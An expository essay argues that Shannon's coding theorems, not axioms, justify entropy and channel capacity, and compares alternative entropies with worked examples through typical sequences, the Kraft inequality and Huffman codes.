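# Coding theorems as the operational justification of entropy and channel capacity

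## Sources, channels, entropy and capacity: the terms and the question

Information theory is the mathematical study of storing and sending data. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded the subject in 1948 with a paper that contained two formulas. The first gives the entropy of a source, which is anything that produces symbols at random. The second gives the capacity of a channel, which is any noisy link that carries symbols from one place to another. Shannon proved that nobody can compress the output of a source below its entropy without losing some of it, and that nobody can send data reliably over a channel faster than its capacity. He also proved that one can come as close to either limit as one likes. These results, the coding theorems, are the usual reason for treating the two formulas as the correct measures rather than merely plausible ones. Anyone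 who proposes a formula for a loose everyday notion, such as information, optimization or agency, has to justify choosing that formula over others, and the coding theorems are the best-known example of a good justification.

### The communication problem

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one place, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. He set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telegraph company builds its equipment before it knows what its customers will send, so the equipment must work for every message in a set of possible messages.

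In this theory, a source is a random process that produces the symbols to be stored or sent. Repeated coin tosses are a source, and so is English text, in which E is more common than Q, and TH more common than XP. English can be treated as random because the designer of a telegraph does not know the next letter but does know roughly how likely each letter is. Shannon showed that frequencies alone can produce text that partly resembles English. He strung words together at random, matching only how often one English word follows another, and the result included the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

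A channel is a rule that gives the probability of each received symbol for each symbol sent. The simplest noisy channel carries binary digits and flips each one with a fixed probability. A code consists of a rule that turns messages into strings of symbols and a rule that turns the strings back into messages.

The unit of measurement is the bit, a word that the statistician John Tukey suggested to Shannon. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit. Ten relays have 2¹⁰ joint positions and store ten bits, so the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. Ralph Hartley had already proposed a logarithmic measure in 1928 for equally likely possibilities.

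Most of the interesting cases have outcomes that are not equally likely. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, describe a race among eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. Numbering the horses would take three bits to report the winner. A better code gives the favourite the string 0, the next three horses 10, 110 and 1110, and the four outsiders six-digit strings that begin with 1111. No string is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where a report ends. The six-digit strings are rarely sent, so the average report is only two bits long.

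Those averages are rates. In compression, the rate is the number of bits a code uses per source symbol, so a lower rate is better. The first horse code has a rate of three and the second has a rate of two. In transmission, the rate is the number of message bits a code carries per use of the channel, so a higher rate is better. Suppose a channel flips one digit in ten, and the sender sends every digit three times while the receiver takes a majority vote. The chance of getting a digit wrong falls from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and the rate is 1/3.

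### Four formulas

The entropy of a source X whose symbols x come up independently with probabilities p(x) is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

Each symbol contributes the logarithm of one over its probability, a large number if the symbol is rare, weighted by how often the symbol occurs. Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1. Heads contributes log₂ 10, or about 3.322, and tails log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.152, so

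H = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits.

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. A source with n symbols has an entropy of at most log₂ n bits, and reaches that maximum only when all n are equally likely. The horse race has an entropy of exactly two bits, which is also the average length of the better code. When symbols depend on earlier ones, as letters do in English, Shannon used the average entropy of the next symbol given the ones before it.

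That last phrase needs a second formula. The conditional entropy of X given Y is the uncertainty that remains about X once one knows Y, on average over the values that Y can take:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂(1/p(x|y)).

Here p(x, y) is the probability that X = x and Y = y, and p(x|y) is the probability that X = x given that Y = y. Let X be the input to the channel that flips one digit in ten, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and let Y be the output. Whichever digit arrives, it is the one sent with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The biased coin has the same two probabilities, so H(X|Y) is again 0.469 bits.

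Mutual information is the difference between the two quantities, the amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the input:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

In the example, the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Mutual information is never negative, is zero when input and output are independent, and stays the same if X and Y are swapped.

Its value depends on the sender as well as on the channel. A sender who only ever transmits 0 has an input entropy of zero, and the mutual information is then zero too, however clean the line. To get a number that belongs to the channel alone, one takes the largest value that any choice of input probabilities gives:

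C = max I(X;Y), over all p(x).

This is the capacity. For the channel that flips one digit in ten, the best choice is to use 0 and 1 equally often, and the capacity is 0.531 bits per use. In this simple form, the formula applies to channels without memory, where the noise on one symbol is independent of the noise on the next. The calculation does not by itself show that anyone can send 0.531 bits of message per digit over this channel, or that no one can send 0.6.

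### Many formulas rise with uncertainty

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, suggest comparing the entropy of a coin with its variance, p(1 − p), which is also zero for a certain outcome and greatest for a fair coin. They also mention Alfréd Rényi's entropies, a family of formulas with one member for each positive value of a parameter α. Shannon's entropy is the limit as α tends to 1. The limit as α grows without bound is the min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely symbol. Here are four candidates, with the variance scaled so that a fair coin scores 1.

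| Measure | Formula for a coin with heads probability p | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon entropy | p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) | 1 | 0.469 |
| Scaled variance | 4p(1 − p) | 1 | 0.36 |
| Rényi entropy, α = 2 | −log₂(p² + (1 − p)²) | 1 | 0.286 |
| Min-entropy | log₂ of one over the larger of p and 1 − p | 1 | 0.152 |

All four measures rank coins in the same order, from the two-headed coin up to the fair one, so requiring only that a measure grow with uncertainty does not rule out any of them.

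With more symbols, the measures can disagree even about which source is more uncertain. Let source A produce four symbols, each with probability 1/4. Let source B produce one symbol with probability 0.6 and sixteen others with probability 0.025 each. Shannon's entropy is 2 bits for A and about 2.57 for B, which makes B more uncertain. The min-entropy is 2 bits for A and about 0.74 for B, which makes A more uncertain. Intuition does not settle which measure to use, because each ranking is right for a different task. A thief with one guess at a password would prefer B, where the best guess works 60 per cent of the time, to A, where any guess works 25 per cent of the time. For storing a long run of symbols in as few bits as possible, A is better, as the source-coding theorem implies.

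There are other arguments for Shannon's formula. It has the same form as the entropy of statistical mechanics, and Shannon derived it from a few axioms, which he then declared unnecessary. Polyanskiy and Wu also mention an experiment on ants, in which the time scouts took to tell other workers where food lay in a branching maze was proportional to the entropy of the location. But if the food is equally likely to be at any of the 2ᵈ ends of a maze with d successive forks, the Shannon entropy and all of Rényi's entropies equal d bits. A result of that kind supports a logarithmic measure but doesn't favor Shannon's entropy over the other Rényi entropies.

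### The best that any code can do

An operational quantity is a number defined by how well anyone could do a particular task. For a source, it is the lowest rate at which a code can compress long runs of symbols and still allow the receiver to recover them. For a channel, it is the highest rate at which a code can carry messages reliably.

On most noisy channels no code is free of error, so "reliably" has to be defined in terms of an accepted error probability. Polyanskiy and Wu do this in steps, without using entropy or mutual information. For n channel uses and an accepted error probability ε, M is the largest number of messages a code can have while staying within ε. The rate of that code is (log₂ M)/n bits per use. The channel's operational capacity is the rate that these best codes can sustain as n grows, in the limit as ε then shrinks towards zero.

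The definition also gives no practical way to find the capacity. For 100 uses of a binary channel at a rate of one half, a code assigns one of 2¹⁰⁰ strings to each of 2⁵⁰ messages. The number of ways to do that has about 34 quadrillion digits, and applying the definition means finding the best code at every length, not just at 100. For the same channel, computing C from the formula requires a search over only a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of sending a 1.

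The word "capacity" therefore has two meanings. Cover and Thomas first distinguish "information" capacity, which is defined by the formula, from "operational" capacity, which is defined through codes. They drop the adjectives only because a theorem shows the two are equal. Polyanskiy and Wu make the same distinction and warn that, from first principles, the formula has no direct interpretation in terms of coding.

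### Achievability and converse

Proving that a number is the limit of a task takes two different kinds of argument, and a card game illustrates both. One player draws a card from a pack of 32, and a second player has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. How many questions does the second player need to be sure?

Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one card among 32. The player splits the pack in half, asks whether the card is in the first half, and keeps halving, leaving 16 cards, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. Four questions are too few because their answers can form only 16 different patterns, so at least two of the 32 cards must share a pattern, and the player cannot tell those two apart.

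The first argument, achievability, requires one method that works, or at least a proof that such a method exists. The second, the converse, has to cover every possible method. It does not depend on how the player chooses the questions, because it counts how many possibilities any set of answers could distinguish. Shannon wrote of "the converse part" of a theorem in 1948, and courses now teach the two halves under these names, as TU Berlin's *Channel Capacity* does.

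The two halves establish the limit only when they give the same number. The code that repeats every digit three times shows that a rate of 1/3 with 2.8 per cent errors is possible on the channel above, but not how much better another code might do. No code can carry more than one message bit per binary digit sent, but this upper bound holds for every binary channel, however noisy, so it does not show how much noise lowers the limit.

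The player in the card game reaches the limit of five questions, whereas codes in general only approach their limit. Achievability for a channel means that at any rate below capacity there are codes whose error probability falls towards zero as the strings grow longer. The converse is that no such codes exist at any rate above capacity.

A coding theorem is a two-sided proof of this kind in which the two halves meet at the value of a formula. Engineers can therefore find the limit with a short calculation instead of a hopeless search through codes. The theorem also gives the formula a meaning that its algebra could not supply. The value 0.531, for example, becomes the number of message bits per digit that the best codes can approach and none can reliably beat. Cover and Thomas, who leave the axiomatic derivation of entropy to an exercise, call the power of these quantities to answer natural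 questions "the ultimate test of the value of these definitions".

Polyanskiy and Wu agree that answers about compression and transmission "singled out Shannon's definition" as the right one, but they do not think it is right for every purpose. In their book they define information more broadly, as the difference between what one believes before and after an observation, and say that the way to measure it depends on the context. On that view, Shannon's entropy is the right measure for the clerk's task, while min-entropy is still more useful to the thief with one guess.

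## Shannon's axioms for entropy and why he called them unnecessary

Shannon's 1948 paper derives the entropy formula three sections before its first coding theorem. Shannon asked whether uncertainty about an outcome could be measured, listed three properties such a measure should reasonably have, and proved that only one formula has all three. He then wrote that his theory did not need this argument.

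### Three requirements

Let H(p₁, …, pₙ) be the uncertainty of a choice among n outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Shannon required that:

1. H is continuous, so that a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in H.
2. When all n outcomes are equally likely, H grows with n.
3. When a choice is split into two successive choices, the original H is the weighted sum of the separate values of H.

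His example of the third has three outcomes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can pick among them in a single step. One can also toss a fair coin first, let heads stand for the first outcome, and after tails choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The final probabilities are the same either way, so the uncertainty should be the same too:

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

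The factor of ½ appears because the second choice arises only half the time. Shannon's formula satisfies the equation, since both sides equal 1.459 bits (the right side is 1 + ½ × 0.918).

The min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome, meets the first two requirements because it is continuous and equals log₂ n for n equally likely outcomes. Only the third requirement rules it out. For Shannon's example, with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙, the left side of the third requirement's equation is 1 and the right side is 1 + ½ × 0.585, or 1.292.

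### From the requirements to the formula

Shannon's proof takes about a page and starts with equally likely outcomes. Let A(n) be the uncertainty of a choice among n such outcomes. A choice among eight is equivalent to three successive choices between two, so the third requirement gives A(8) = 3A(2). In general, A(sᵐ) = mA(s).

Logarithms have this property, and the second requirement, that A grows with n, rules out any other function. 3¹⁰ is 59,049, which lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, so 10A(3) lies between 15A(2) and 16A(2), and the ratio A(3)/A(2) is between 1.5 and 1.6. The ratio log 3/log 2 is in the same interval for the same reason. Starting from 3¹⁰⁰ instead narrows the interval to between 1.58 and 1.59, and higher powers make it arbitrarily small, so the two ratios are equal. The same argument works for any other pair of numbers, so A(n) = K log n for some positive constant K.

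Unequal probabilities come next. Imagine six equally likely tickets, three marked A, two marked B and one marked C. Drawing a ticket has an uncertainty of K log 6. One could also draw the letter first and then a ticket with that letter, so

K log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + K(½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1).

Moving the last term to the other side leaves

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = K(½ log 2 + ⅓ log 3 + ⅙ log 6),

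in which each probability multiplies the logarithm of its own reciprocal. The same trick works for any probabilities that are fractions, and continuity covers the rest. This is Shannon's Theorem 2: the only measure that meets the three requirements is

H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The constant K only sets the unit.

Mathematicians later found that Shannon had assumed more than he needed. Csiszár's *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008) surveys the results. In 1956 D. K. Faddeev dropped the second requirement and asked for continuity only in choices between two outcomes. Without the second requirement, the argument from powers of 2 and 3 fails, and a lemma about functions on the whole numbers replaces it: if f(nm) = f(n) + f(m), and the gap between f(n) and f(n + 1) shrinks to zero, then f is a multiple of the logarithm. Paul Erdős had proved this lemma in 1946, and Rényi's *On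 Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961) gave a much simpler proof. Others showed that continuity could be weakened to the requirement that H be bounded. All these versions keep the splitting rule.

### How Shannon ranked his reasons

Directly after Theorem 2, Shannon wrote that the theorem and its assumptions are "in no way necessary for the present theory". He included them to lend "a certain plausibility" to later definitions, whose real justification "will reside in their implications". He then listed properties of H that he said "further substantiate" it as a reasonable measure. For example, H rises whenever two probabilities move closer together.

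Shannon speaks of justifying a quantity at three later points, and each time the justification is a theorem about communication. The first is at the start of section 9, where he promises to justify treating H as the rate at which a source produces information. His reason is that H fixes how much channel capacity the source needs, which he proves in Theorem 9, the source-coding theorem.

The second concerns the conditional entropy of a channel's input given its output, which Shannon called the equivocation. He considered a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and gets one in a hundred wrong. Subtracting the equivocation shows that 919 bits of information get through each second. The more obvious calculation, subtracting the ten expected errors, gives 990. But it would also give 500 bits a second for a line so noisy that its output had nothing to do with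 its input, because half the digits would still be right by chance. Subtracting the equivocation gives zero for that line.

So far that is only a better guess. In Theorem 10, Shannon supposes an observer who can see both ends of the line and sends corrections to the receiver over a second line. If the second line's capacity equals the equivocation, here 81 bits a second, the observer can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and with any less capacity this is impossible. Shannon says the theorem justifies the equivocation as "the unique appropriate measure".

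Shannon offered no axioms for channel capacity or for the mutual information used to define it. Instead, he stated the limits on reliable transmission and called them "the main justification for the definition of C". Engineers relied on capacity for the next seven decades, and Fullwood (2021) found no axioms for mutual information in the literature of that period. He supplied six in *An axiomatic characterization of mutual information*.

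Not everyone accepted this ranking. Jakšić (2018), in *Lectures on Entropy. Part I*, quotes Shannon's disclaimer and remarks that others "beg to differ", since axiom systems for entropy became a research field of their own. *Extropy* (2011) says that Shannon "slighted" his own theorem. It also reports that the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who recognized how much depends on the third requirement, doubted that anyone had found an adequate basis for calling entropy the unique measure of information.

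### Other axioms, other entropies

Jaynes had reason to doubt the axiom about splitting a choice into two stages. The axiom weights the uncertainty of the second stage by the probability of reaching it and adds the result to the uncertainty of the first. This rule is less obvious than the requirement that splitting a choice leave the total uncertainty unchanged.

Rényi looked at a weaker rule, that the uncertainties of two independent experiments should add up. Shannon's entropy obeys it, but so does every member of the family

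H_α(P) = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ pᵢ^α, for α > 0 and α ≠ 1.

These are the Rényi entropies. Rényi also reached them by changing how Shannon's entropy averages log₂(1/p) over the outcomes. He replaced the ordinary average with an exponential one, which converts each value x to 2^((1−α)x), averages the results and converts back. For α = 2 and Shannon's three outcomes, the converted values are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, their weighted average is 7/18, and converting back gives log₂(18/7), or 1.363. Rényi thought it appropriate to call the whole family measures of entropy.

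Jan Havrda and František Charvát published a different family in 1967:

H^α(P) = c_α (Σ pᵢ^α − 1), for α ≠ 0 and α ≠ 1.

Here c_α is a constant, positive for α between 0 and 1 and negative for α above 1. Physicists call this the Tsallis entropy, after Constantino Tsallis, who proposed it for statistical physics in 1988. With α = 2 and c_α = −2, it becomes 2(1 − Σ pᵢ²). For a coin, this is 4p(1 − p), four times the variance.

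The table applies Shannon's splitting rule to his own example.

| Measure | H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon | 1.459 | 1.459 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 1.363 | 1.424 |
| Havrda–Charvát, α = 2 | 1.222 | 1.444 |

The Havrda–Charvát entropy does satisfy a splitting rule, but the weight is the probability of reaching the second stage, raised to the power α. With a weight of ¼ instead of ½, the last entry becomes 1.222 and the two sides agree. However, the entropies of independent experiments no longer add. At α = 2, two fair coins together have a Havrda–Charvát entropy of 1.5, although each has an entropy of 1.

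*An axiomatic characterization of generalized entropies under analyticity condition* (2013) explains that the Rényi and Havrda–Charvát entropies come from generalizing the same axiom. Rényi's changes the kind of average, and Havrda and Charvát's changes the rule of addition. Shannon's version doesn't require fewer assumptions either. Csiszár points out that the altered splitting rule leads to the Havrda–Charvát formula without assuming continuity or boundedness, whereas the original rule needs an assumption of this kind.

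### The best case for axioms

The axioms that are hardest to quarrel with date from 1974, when János Aczél, Bruno Forte and C. T. Ng managed without any splitting rule. They asked for four things:

- Relabelling the outcomes does not change the uncertainty.
- Adding an impossible outcome does not change it.
- The uncertainties of independent experiments add up.
- The uncertainty of two experiments together is never more than the sum of their separate uncertainties.

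Csiszár calls this the "intuitively most appealing" of the axiomatic results. The only measures that qualify are Shannon's entropy, the Hartley entropy (the logarithm of the number of outcomes with non-zero probability), and sums of positive multiples of the two. Requiring the measure to be continuous for two outcomes rules out the Hartley entropy, which jumps from 0 to 1 bit as soon as a second outcome becomes possible.

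The Havrda–Charvát entropies fail the third condition. The Rényi entropies fail the fourth, except for Shannon's and the Hartley entropy, which is the limit as α tends to 0. Jakšić sets the Rényi case as an exercise. Suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.1 but never land tails together. At α = 2 each coin has a Rényi entropy of 0.286, so the separate entropies sum to 0.573, but the joint entropy is 0.600. It is strange for a measure of uncertainty to rise because two coins are linked. The joint Shannon entropy is 0.922, which is below the separate total of 0.938.

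Li, Chen and Asoodeh (2026), in *Lossless Source Coding with Marginal Distribution Constraint*, weakened the fourth condition further. In one version, it applies only to variables that all have the same distribution, and they add the condition that a function of a variable is never more uncertain than the variable itself. These conditions still lead to the same two entropies. Their proof rests on a new coding theorem. If a code can recover n source symbols exactly from m code symbols that each have a prescribed distribution, any measure that meets the axioms must assign the n source symbols at most m times the uncertainty of one code symbol. The coding theorem gives the smallest possible ratio of m to n. Applying it in both directions, between an arbitrary source and a collection of fair and nearly certain coins, determines the measure completely.

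Even axioms this natural have two difficulties. The first is that continuity, which rules out the Hartley entropy, is a reasonable requirement for some tasks but not for others. If every message must be encoded in the same number of bits and no error is acceptable, the number of bits needed is the Hartley entropy, rounded up. The Hartley entropy jumps when an outcome's probability rises from zero, and for this task it should, because even a one-in-a-million outcome needs its own codeword.

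The other difficulty is with the fourth condition itself. In *Generalized Entropies*, Dupuis, Krämer and colleagues (2012) measure uncertainty by the number of perfectly random bits one can extract from an unevenly distributed random value. Let R be equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 2²⁰. Let X equal R when R is in the lower half of the range and 0 otherwise, and let Y equal R when R is in the upper half and 0 otherwise. Each of X and Y is 0 half the time, so neither can yield more than one perfectly random bit. Together they reveal R, which yields 20. The pair therefore has far more of this kind of uncertainty than its parts put together, which correctly reflects how many bits one can extract. Dupuis and colleagues conclude that some popular axioms are incompatible with measures defined by tasks, and call the choice of axioms "ultimately a matter of taste".

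### What the axioms are good for

Csiszár, who had worked on axioms himself, sided with Shannon at the end of his survey. He held that a quantity's use as a measure of information is justified by the theorems, "if any", that show its operational significance. He knew of one case in which axioms had led to a new measure of practical interest, Havrda and Charvát's work of 1967. Rényi's axiomatic work had also started research that later found operational meanings for a previously unused measure, including in data compression and cryptography. Two successes are few for a large literature spanning sixty years, which Csiszár said contained "many good and many weak papers". He thought its main results of the previous thirty years interested mostly specialists in functional equations.

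Axioms can also show which property distinguishes one measure from similar ones. Fullwood notes that the conditional entropy of Y given X satisfies all of his six axioms for mutual information except symmetry, and that the joint entropy of X and Y satisfies all except the one requiring mutual information to be zero when one of the variables is constant. Someone who needs a measure with both properties can therefore rule out conditional entropy and joint entropy.

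The benefit of uniqueness theorems that Csiszár singles out is that they can prove that no measure has certain desirable properties, which saves people from looking for one. In an example from his survey, a forecaster gives probabilities for three or more outcomes, then receives a penalty that depends only on the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Honesty minimizes her expected penalty, whatever she believes, only if the penalty is the logarithm of one over that probability, apart from a change of scale or an added constant. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is then Shannon's entropy. Any other penalty that encourages honesty must also depend on the probabilities she gave to the outcomes that did not occur.

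## The source-coding theorem: entropy as the limit of compression

Shannon justified his entropy formula with Theorem 9 of his paper. Suppose a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol and a noiseless line carries C binary digits a second. Then codes exist that send symbols over the line at average rates arbitrarily close to C/H symbols a second, and no code can exceed C/H. A code therefore needs an average of at least H binary digits per symbol, and a good one needs barely more. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.1, H is 0.469, so a record of a million tosses should shrink to about 469,000 bits.

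One proof counts the sequences a source is likely to produce. Another uses the lengths of codewords, the strings that a code assigns to symbols or blocks of symbols.

### Typical sequences

Toss the coin 1,000 times. Any particular sequence with exactly 100 heads has a probability of 0.1¹⁰⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰⁰, which is 2^(−469). The exponent is no accident. A long run of N independent symbols usually contains about p₁N copies of the first symbol, p₂N copies of the second, and so on, so its probability is about

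p₁^(p₁N) × p₂^(p₂N) × … = 2^(−NH).

To check the equation, take the base-2 logarithm of the left side. It is N Σ p log₂ p, or −NH.

The law of large numbers makes "about" precise. Write down log₂(1/p) for every symbol as it appears, here 3.322 for each head and 0.152 for each tail. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the separate probabilities, so these numbers add up to the logarithm of one over the sequence's probability. Their expected value is H, and the average of many independent draws is very likely to be close to the expected value. This gives Shannon's Theorem 3. Choose any tolerance δ and any small probability ε. Once N is large enough, all sequences satisfy

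|(1/N) log₂(1/p(sequence)) − H| < δ,

except for a group whose total probability is less than ε. Textbooks call the sequences that satisfy the inequality typical.

*The Source Coding Theorem* (MacKay, 2003) lists fifteen random sequences of 100 tosses of such a coin. Here NH is 46.9, and the probabilities of the fifteen sequences range from 2^(−65.9) to 2^(−37.3). The most likely sequence, 100 tails, has probability 2^(−15.2), but it is only one sequence and was not among the fifteen.

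The probabilities of those samples vary widely, and MacKay warns against imagining that typical sequences are equally likely. In 1,000 tosses, the number of heads is between 72 and 128 about 99.7 per cent of the time. Each extra head makes a sequence nine times less likely, so the probabilities of sequences in this range run from 2^(−380) down to 2^(−558). The theorem concerns only the size of the exponent divided by N, which stays within 0.09 of 0.469.

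### Numbering the typical sequences

Each typical sequence has a probability of at least 2^(−N(H+δ)), and these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(N(H+δ)) typical sequences. N(H + δ) bits, rounded up, are therefore enough to number them. To a first approximation, 2^469 of the 2^1000 possible sequences of 1,000 tosses carry nearly all the probability, and 469 bits can number them.

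Cover and Thomas turn this into a code that makes no errors. If the sequence is typical, the sender transmits a 0 followed by its number in a list of typical sequences. If not, the sender transmits a 1 followed by its number in a list of all possible sequences, which gives no compression but is rarely needed. The receiver learns from the first digit how many more to expect.

For 1,000 tosses, with 72 to 128 heads counting as typical, the short form takes 559 digits and the long form 1,001. The average is about 560 digits, or 0.56 bits per toss, which is well above the entropy of 0.469 because the tolerance is still large. For a million tosses, a range of three standard deviations still covers 99.7 per cent of the probability, but the standard deviation is only 300 heads in a million, and the average falls to 0.473 bits per toss. Longer sequences allow both δ and ε to be as small as we like,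 so the rate approaches H, which is the achievability half of the theorem.

### Why fewer bits fail

Now suppose the encoder uses only N(H − 2δ) bits. Strings of that length can distinguish at most 2^(N(H−2δ)) sequences, and the receiver will get every other sequence wrong. The probability of decoding correctly is therefore at most the total probability that this many sequences can cover.

Some of them are typical. Each of those has a probability of at most 2^(−N(H−δ)), so together they cover at most

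2^(N(H−2δ)) × 2^(−N(H−δ)) = 2^(−Nδ).

The rest are atypical and add at most ε. Both amounts shrink towards zero as N grows, so the receiver is almost certain to be wrong. The bound holds for every choice of sequences.

At a rate of 0.4 bits per toss, the 2^400 most probable sequences of 1,000 tosses have a total probability of about 2 per cent. For 10,000 tosses, the 2^4000 most probable sequences have a total probability of less than one in a hundred billion.

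Of the four measures of a coin's uncertainty, entropy is therefore the one that describes compression. The other three are all below 0.4 for the 0.1 coin, so using any of them as the compression rate would lose nearly every long message.

### One number for every share of the probability

An engineer might insist on covering 99 per cent of the probability, or settle for half of it. One would expect the required rate to depend on that choice. Shannon's Theorem 4 shows that in the limit it does not. Arrange the sequences of length N from most to least probable, and let n(q) be the number one must take, starting from the top, to reach a total probability of q. Then

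(log₂ n(q))/N → H as N grows, for every q strictly between 0 and 1.

This is how the convergence looks for the 0.1 coin, in bits per toss.

| Number of tosses | q = 1% | q = 50% | q = 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.462 | 0.469 | 0.476 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.4683 | 0.4690 | 0.4697 |

Making the sequence a hundred times longer shrinks the gap between the columns' values by a factor of ten. In Shannon's words, the growth rate is H "regardless of our interpretation of 'reasonably probable'". Because of this result, a single number can describe a source, instead of a curve with a separate rate for each accepted chance of failure. Some people even define entropy by this limit.

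The theorem excludes q = 1, where covering every sequence takes one full bit per toss, the Hartley entropy. As MacKay points out, a tiny tolerance for error is enough to bring the rate down to H. Most of the 2^1000 sequences in the complete list for 1,000 tosses have around 500 heads, and this coin almost never produces one of them.

Theorem 4 also assumes that the source is ergodic, which means roughly that all its long sequences have the same statistics. Suppose someone picks a coin at the start, a fair one with probability 0.2 or the 0.1 coin with probability 0.8, and tosses only that coin. The probable sequences of the 0.1 coin come first in the ordering, so the limit is 0.469 for any q below 0.8. Above 0.8 the set must also include the fair coin's sequences, and the limit jumps to 1. Shannon described such steps in an appendix. The entropy of this mixed source is 0.575 bits per toss.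 This is the correct limit for the average length of a code, but hardly any long record compresses to that length, because each one needs either about 0.469 bits per toss or about 1.

### Code lengths and the Kraft inequality

Counting sequences shows that good codes exist for very long messages. For short messages, looking at codeword lengths is an easier way to find out how well a code can do.

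In a prefix code, such as the one for the horse race, no codeword is the beginning of another. Think of all the strings of ten binary digits. Half of them begin with 0, a quarter begin with 10, and in general a codeword of length l is the beginning of a fraction 2^(−l) of them. No string can begin with two codewords of a prefix code, because the shorter codeword would then be the beginning of the longer one. The fractions therefore do not overlap, and they add up to at most 1:

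Σ 2^(−l(x)) ≤ 1.

The codeword lengths ℓ of any binary prefix code satisfy the Kraft inequality, Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1, named after the engineer Leon Kraft. The lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 just meet the limit, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1. The lengths 1, 2, 2 and 3 add up to 1⅛, so no prefix code has them. Conversely, if a set of lengths satisfies the inequality, one can build a prefix code by assigning codewords from shortest to longest, each time taking the next string of the required length that doesn't begin with an earlier codeword. Some codes that are not prefix codes can still be decoded without ambiguity, but they satisfy the same inequality, so using them doesn't allow shorter lengths.

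To see what this implies for the average length L = Σ p(x) l(x), let S be the sum in the Kraft inequality and let q(x) = 2^(−l(x))/S. The values q(x) are positive and add up to 1, so they form a set of probabilities. A little algebra gives

L = H + Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)) + log₂(1/S).

The last term cannot be negative, because S is at most 1. The middle term is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, D(p‖q), which cannot be negative either. The natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, so Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) ≤ 0, and reversing the sign gives the result. Hence L is at least H, and the two are equal only if every codeword has length exactly log₂(1/p).

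Those lengths are usually not whole numbers, but one can round them up. Rounding up only makes the fractions 2^(−l) smaller, so they still add up to at most 1 and a prefix code exists. Rounding adds less than one digit to each codeword. The best code therefore satisfies

H ≤ L < H + 1.

The extra digit can be a serious waste when coding a single coin toss. But the coder can treat N symbols as one large symbol with entropy NH. The best average length for the block is between NH and NH + 1, so the rate per symbol is between H and H + 1/N. This proves the theorem again, this time for error-free codes with variable-length codewords. The result concerns average length, and minimizing a penalty that rises faster than length can lead to a different entropy.

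### Two sources worked through

Shannon illustrated the theorem with a source of four independent letters. A has a probability of 1/2, B of 1/4, and C and D of 1/8 each, so

H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 7/4 bits.

To construct the code, he listed the letters from most to least probable and, for each letter, added up the probabilities of those before it. He wrote each total as a binary fraction and kept the first log₂(1/p) digits, where p is the letter's probability, rounding the number of digits up if necessary.

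| Letter | Probability | Total before it | In binary | Codeword |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.10 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3/4 | 0.110 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0.111 | 111 |

The average length is exactly 7/4 digits, because every probability is a power of one half and no length needs rounding. The message ABACABAD becomes 01001100100111, which has 14 digits, compared with 16 if each letter had a fixed two-digit label. A line that carries 700 digits a second can carry 400 of these letters a second. In the coded stream, 0 and 1 are equally likely and independent of earlier digits, so each digit has an entropy of one bit, and compressing the stream again would not shorten it.

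A code for single tosses of the 0.1 coin must use at least one digit per toss, which is more than twice the entropy. In 1952 David Huffman published a procedure that always finds a prefix code with the smallest possible average length. It merges the two least probable items into one, adds their probabilities, and repeats until a single item remains. Each merger adds one digit to the codewords of the items it joins, 0 for one branch and 1 for the other.

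For pairs of tosses, the probabilities are 0.81 for two tails, 0.09 for each of the mixed pairs and 0.01 for two heads. Huffman's procedure first merges 0.01 with 0.09, then the resulting 0.10 with the other 0.09, and then 0.19 with 0.81. The codewords have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the average is

0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.29 digits per pair,

or 0.645 per toss. For triples, three tails get a single digit, the three sequences with one head get three digits each, and the other four get five. The average is 1.598 digits, or 0.533 per toss.

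| Tosses per block | Huffman code, bits per toss | Upper bound, H + 1/N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.469 |
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.493 | 0.719 |

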